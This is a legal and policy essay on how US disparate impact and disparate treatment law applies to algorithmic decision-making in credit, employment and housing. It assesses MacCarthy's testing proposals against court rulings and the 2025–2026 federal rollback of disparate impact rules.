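*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose from promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%). The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate was 0.54, far below four-fifths, and the ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion were all white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued for disparate treatment.

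They won by five votes to four. The Court held that the city had discarded the results because of race. Under Title VII, an employer may take such a step to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. In addition to a large gap in pass rates, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative.

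Hart (2011) argues that *Ricci*, although technically a disparate treatment case, may have damaged disparate impact law as much as *Wards Cove*, a 1989 decision that made disparate impact claims harder to prove. According to Hart, both decisions show that many justices deeply doubt that racial inequalities persist because of continuing institutional bias. The antisubordination theory rests on the belief that they do.

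The Court did say in *Ricci* that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The New Haven firefighters had already studied for and taken their exam, but a developer who compares models before using any of them has not upset anyone's expectations in that way.

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court was more receptive to disparate impact claims. A nonprofit argued that Texas gave too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act permits disparate impact claims, which can expose disguised or unconscious prejudice. But it required plaintiffs to identify a policy that causes the disparity, and it warned that racial targets or quotas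 could raise serious constitutional questions. The decision therefore supports searching for less discriminatory alternatives, but it does little to justify designing an algorithm to meet a statistical parity target.

### What *Students for Fair Admissions* changed

In June 2023 the Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The majority found that the universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure, that the programs relied on stereotypes and had no logical end point, and that race counted against some applicants. Because places are limited, an advantage for one applicant is a disadvantage for another. A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, but it must judge the applicant's own experience rather than their race.

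The decision weakens the legal basis for MacCarthy's exception. The Court accepted that government may sometimes use race to remedy specific, identified violations of the law, but it did not accept a group's general disadvantage in society as a sufficient reason. Opponents of subordination most want to correct that general disadvantage.

The ruling interpreted the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds government, and Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds, so it does not directly govern every lender or employer. Xiang (2022) discusses government bodies and private companies separately, drawing on affirmative action cases for the former and on disparate impact and disparate treatment doctrine for the latter. But Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a concurring opinion that Title VII uses essentially the same words as Title VI, which gives challengers an argument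 against private employers. A lender might answer that loans are less competitive than college places because it can approve one more person without refusing another, but that answer would not help an employer with one vacancy.

### How race can enter a model

Courts will probably allow less than MacCarthy's exception requires, but much depends on how the designer uses race. The safest method is to compare models that don't use race and, among those that predict equally well, choose the one with the smallest disparity. The applicant's race then has no effect on the score. This choice still has a racial aim, however, and opponents have challenged similar policies. For example, a selective public high school in Virginia replaced its entrance exam with a system that reserved places for top students at each middle school, partly to increase diversity. A federal appeals court upheld the policy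 in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting.

Adding points for one group or giving it a lower cutoff is much riskier. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly barred employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment tests because of race or sex. An employer that copied Binns's 100-point adjustment would probably break that rule, even if it believed the adjustment made the scores more accurate.

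Hellman's proposal falls between these methods. She distinguishes different cutoffs from different "tracks", in which a model uses race only to decide which other facts are informative. She thinks a racial classification only sometimes amounts to disparate treatment, so the law is less of a barrier than many designers assume. She also considers *Ricci* irrelevant to her proposal. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* similarly argues that courts and agencies should let employers use some machine learning fairness techniques without risking disparate treatment liability.

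On the other side, the law professor Sonja Starr argued in a 2023 article, which Caro and colleagues cite, that explicitly racialized algorithms in law and medicine are illegal. The difficulty shows in Hellman's housing example, where a Black defendant and a white defendant could give identical answers, including about unstable housing, and receive different scores because of their race. Hellman can reply that the different scores are more accurate, which answers the worry about misclassification but not an objection to classifying people by race. Hellman also wrote three years before the Court took such a hard line on race in admissions. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) considered an employer that lets a promotion model use race to counteract the disparity a race-blind version would produce, and found the answers "not clear". They are probably less favorable to the employer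 now.

The method of equalizing error rates matters as much as the goal. In the loan example, better information about group B would help its good borrowers without hurting anyone in group A. The likely alternative is to deliberately make predictions for group A less accurate. If the groups were racial, that would invite the disparate treatment claim that the Brookings paper warns of, and Hellman's argument for greater accuracy would not justify it.

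## What did MacCarthy propose for credit, employment and housing, and does the law still support it?

MacCarthy's 2019 proposals work best if companies have some reason to fear a disparate impact claim. Since April 2025 the federal government has been trying to remove that reason. In Executive Order 14281, President Trump told agencies to review their rules on disparate impact liability and consider changing or repealing them. In a January proposal, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, HUD (2026), quoted Trump's argument that the law guarantees equality of opportunity, "not outcomes", and that disparate impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" wherever outcomes differ. In an August notice, HUD (2026) repeated his complaint that employers avoid useful job tests for fear of lawsuits, so people miss out on jobs that would suit them.

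The claim about a presumption doesn't fit the three-stage test, in which a disparity is only the first step and a company can still win by justifying its system. The complaint about job tests is more plausible, because lawsuits are expensive and a cautious employer might drop a good test to avoid one, even if it might win in court.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, so agencies began by changing their own rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which bans discrimination by recipients of federal funds. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).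 These repeals matter because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, which left agencies to enforce the disparate impact rules.

Some states are resisting. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, and said they would continue to enforce them. The National Fair Housing Alliance, NFHA (2026), an advocacy group that welcomed the guidance, says it covers areas including housing, lending, employment, education and health care.

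### Testing before release

MacCarthy's recommendations to companies in the Brookings paper amount to this procedure:

1. The developer tests the system for disparate impact before using or selling it.
2. If there is a disparity, the developer searches for a less discriminatory alternative.
3. The developer adopts any technical fix that reduces the disparity at reasonable cost.
4. The company tells the public if its system still has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class.
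5. The company gives outside researchers or auditors enough information to check its results.

MacCarthy wants developers to test their systems for disparate impact first, because many companies that buy these systems lack the expertise to do so. Developers already give customers studies of their products' accuracy, and he wants them to provide disparate impact analyses too. Buyers would still have to check their own results, because a disparity depends partly on who applies. A hiring tool that favors people with a certain certificate might cause no disparity in one city but a large one in another, where fewer Black applicants have had the chance to earn it.

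MacCarthy's best evidence for testing early is the hospital software that predicted patients' costs instead of their health needs. He says "routine statistical tests" would have revealed its bias against Black patients, but the developer didn't run them before hospitals widely adopted the software.

But the developer would have needed to choose the right test. Black patients made up about 12% of the patients in the original study and 17.7% of those selected for extra care, so the software selected them at a higher rate than white patients and would have easily passed the four-fifths rule. To find the bias, a tester had to compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score, using a measure of health other than cost.

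### Technical fixes and deliberate adjustments

For MacCarthy, a technical fix removes bias that the model itself has added. The hospital software could be fixed this way, and its developer began working with researchers on a version that would be less biased and better at predicting who needed care. A company has little reason to refuse a fix that improves both fairness and accuracy. MacCarthy adds that a company that passes up a reasonable fix may be liable for disparate impact.

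In a deliberate adjustment, the developer moves a model's results toward statistical parity or equal error rates, perhaps by using race or a close proxy for it, even though the model reflects a real inequality. Because these adjustments reduce accuracy and carry legal risk, MacCarthy leaves the choice to the company instead of recommending them in general.

Whether a change counts as a technical fix or an adjustment depends on what the model is supposed to predict. If the hospitals had wanted to predict costs, switching to health needs would have made the software less accurate, and the switch would have looked like an adjustment. Employers face the same difficulty when they train a model on supervisors' ratings. If supervisors underrate women, a correction will make the model worse at predicting ratings but may make it better at predicting performance. A company that never questions what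 its model should predict will probably classify some technical fixes as adjustments and feel free to reject them.

"Reasonable cost" is also hard to define. MacCarthy acknowledges that when past discrimination has kept people out of the data, a company can spend more to find the qualified people among them than it earns from them. He suggests that lenders could make loans to members of protected classes who narrowly miss the usual standards, then use the results to identify good borrowers more accurately. The lender would pay for any extra defaults, but much of the benefit might go to later applicants, including its competitors' customers.

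### Why MacCarthy wants the law to require testing

MacCarthy didn't expect enough companies to follow his procedure voluntarily. Courts had grown skeptical of disparate impact claims, and the law was difficult to enforce against algorithms, so developers had less reason to test their algorithms as a legal precaution. The federal retreat since 2025 has reduced the legal risk further, which strengthens his argument.

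The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Democrats introduced in Congress in April 2019, would have made testing compulsory for companies with more than $50 million in annual receipts or data on at least a million people or devices, and for data brokers of any size. The FTC would have had two years to write rules requiring these companies to assess their high-risk systems for problems such as inaccuracy, bias and discrimination, and to "reasonably address" the results. Companies could have kept the assessments secret.

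In an October 2019 paper on the bill, MacCarthy predicted that the FTC would model the assessments on existing disparate impact analysis. But the bill's sponsors had left the FTC to define bias, discrimination and unfairness, and to decide what companies must do if they found any. If an ad for high-paying jobs reached more men than women, for example, the FTC might require the company to give both an equal chance of seeing it. MacCarthy called this "a substantial intrusion into the ad marketplace".

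He also corrected a suggestion in the sponsors' press release that algorithms were exempt from anti-discrimination law. He thought the bill would be more useful for settling doubtful cases, such as a bank whose website shows its best credit card offers only to people who look like good credit risks. He thought the bill was unlikely to pass on its own, and Congress did not pass it.

In the Brookings paper, MacCarthy offered the alternative of amending the existing anti-discrimination statutes so that each requires assessments in the area it covers. Companies would send the results to the agency that enforces the statute and publish them. The agencies could conduct their own assessments, obtain data from companies and approve outside researchers to work with it.

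This plan would not ask the FTC to invent a new definition of discrimination, but it would rely on the agencies that, in 2026, are withdrawing from disparate impact enforcement. Publishing the assessments would therefore matter more than sending them to regulators, since private plaintiffs and state officials could use them too.

One objection to the bill also applies to MacCarthy's alternative. In *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, New argued that decisions with a high risk of harm should be treated the same whether a person or an algorithm makes them. Testing only algorithms would suggest that they are less trustworthy than people and discourage companies from using them. A defender of the bill can answer that one flawed program may affect millions of people, and that a program is much easier to retest than a loan officer. But New has identified a real risk, because an employer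 could escape the requirement by returning to unstructured interviews, which may be more biased than the software.

The assessments that New preferred were voluntary and would give companies some protection from liability. Like MacCarthy, he thought companies had little incentive to do them otherwise. But his solution depends on the threat of liability, and companies gain little from protection against claims that federal regulators no longer plan to bring.

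### Credit

MacCarthy's example in credit is Upstart, a company that assesses borrowers using machine learning and data beyond the usual credit records. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gave Upstart a letter of limited regulatory assurance in return for regular reports on its lending. Two years later the CFPB found that Upstart's model approved more loans, at lower interest rates, across all racial and ethnic groups. It found no disparities requiring further action. MacCarthy cited the case to show that regulators could apply disparate impact analysis to machine learning.

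However, a model can help every group and still widen the gap between them. Suppose a new model raises approvals from 50% to 70% for white applicants and from 40% to 50% for Black applicants. Both groups gain, but the ratio of the Black approval rate to the white approval rate falls from 0.80 to 0.71.

Upstart later went through the kind of outside review that MacCarthy recommends. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart offered worse terms to a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, which is historically Black, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the analysis but agreed to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified a possible less discriminatory alternative. Its final report, in 2024, left unresolved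 a dispute with Upstart over whether the alternative predicted default well enough. Independent auditors can therefore find an alternative without persuading the lender to adopt it, and legal pressure matters most at that point.

Much of the federal pressure has since gone. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) ended the "effects test", the agency's name for disparate impact, as of July 21, 2026. Lenders still may not use a neutral factor as a deliberate stand-in for race. The CFPB argued that the statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits without mentioning effects, and that the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers disparate impact. The agency was also concerned that liability might lead lenders to consider race when designing policies, and might deter innovation. It received about 64,500 comments, and most commenters opposed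 the change. Many argued that lenders' growing use of AI makes disparate impact more important for detecting discrimination.

The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, responds in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that regulators of both parties had accepted the effects test for almost 50 years. When Congress rewrote the statute in 1976, a Senate committee report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited the Supreme Court's leading employment case on disparate impact. The CFPB answers that a committee report can't supply words missing from the statute. Both sides have a serious argument. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a borrower could still bring a disparate impact claim and ask the court to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

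Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. NFHA filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, arguing in part that the rule conflicts with the statute and that the CFPB responded inadequately to comments. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, as their lawyers announced in NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Neither court appears to have ruled yet.

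The rule also restricts MacCarthy's idea of lending to people who narrowly miss the usual standards. Special purpose credit programs offer credit to people who would otherwise be refused. The law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that for-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programs. A lender could still run the experiment by approving applicants of every race who fall just below its cutoff, but it would learn less about any one group for the same money.

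Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages and other home loans under the Fair Housing Act. For credit cards, car loans and most personal loans, NCLC points to state law, which is strong in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York, among others. Whether an applicant has a claim over the kind of personal loan Upstart is best known for may therefore depend on the state.

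### Employment

MacCarthy uses Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which disproportionately rejected women, to show that assessments can work. In the October 2019 paper, he writes that the company knew of its legal risk and "wisely" used the analysis in deciding to give up the project. If he is right about the motive, weaker liability would make such decisions less common. But according to the Reuters report he cites, the tool also often recommended unqualified people, so Amazon had another good reason to abandon it.

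MacCarthy's procedure still has its strongest legal support in employment. Congress wrote disparate impact, including the three-stage test, into Title VII in 1991. Neither the president nor the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, can repeal that provision, and workers can sue even if the EEOC declines to take up their case.

But the EEOC can withdraw its advice. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring. These are apparently the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule. Rescinding them would leave employers liable but remove the main federal explanation of how to avoid liability. An employer could still use the 80% threshold as a warning sign, but would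 have less reason to expect that meeting it would satisfy anyone.

### Housing

In March 2019 HUD charged Facebook with housing discrimination, alleging that the company's algorithms excluded some minority groups from the audience for housing ads even without instructions from an advertiser. MacCarthy cited the charge as proof that the Fair Housing Act already covers algorithms that target ads.

The dispute ended in a 2022 settlement between the Justice Department and Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta agreed to build a system to reduce differences, by sex and estimated race, between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who see it. This is close to the statistical parity requirement for ads that MacCarthy thought the FTC might impose under the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The government obtained Meta's agreement under an existing law, the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

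By the time MacCarthy wrote about the Facebook case, HUD was also proposing to make disparate impact claims harder to win. Its August 2019 proposal would have given companies new defenses for their risk models. A lender could have defeated a claim by showing that its own model predicted credit risk and that the main inputs were not proxies for a protected class. It could also have done so by showing that it had used a recognized outside vendor's model as intended.

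MacCarthy submitted a comment to HUD on the proposal's weaknesses that October. In the Brookings paper, he explained that under the proposal plaintiffs might never get the chance to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed, which he considers the most important stage. A lender using a standard vendor's model could have won even if another model on the market predicted default equally well with half the disparity. HUD issued a final rule in September 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked it before it took effect, and HUD restored its 2013 rule in 2023.

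In January 2026, HUD proposed to repeal that rule and leave disparate impact to the courts. It argued that the case law keeps developing and that courts no longer defer to the agency's interpretation. The repeal was still a proposal in August, and HUD doesn't appear to have finalized it since.

Plaintiffs could still rely on *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 Supreme Court decision that allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. In one respect, a repeal would harm them less than the 2019 proposal, because it would not create a special defense for lenders that buy their models from a vendor. The greater loss would be in enforcement, because people who never see a housing ad are unlikely to know about it, let alone sue, and HUD has little reason to bring another case like the one against Facebook on a theory it is trying to abandon.

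In the August notice, which extends the planned repeal to HUD's rules for recipients of its funds, HUD objects to the kind of testing MacCarthy recommends. Recipients may not know about a disparity until they investigate, so HUD argues that under threat of liability they have to pay for an impact analysis and are then pushed to use race to change the results. MacCarthy thinks a company should never be surprised to learn that its system harms a protected class, and he would consider the analysis worth the money. HUD's worry about racial balancing is a reasonable objection to some deliberate adjustments, but a much weaker one to a technical fix like the one for the hospital software, which required the developer to measure patients' health properly without requiring hospitals to treat anyone differently because of race.
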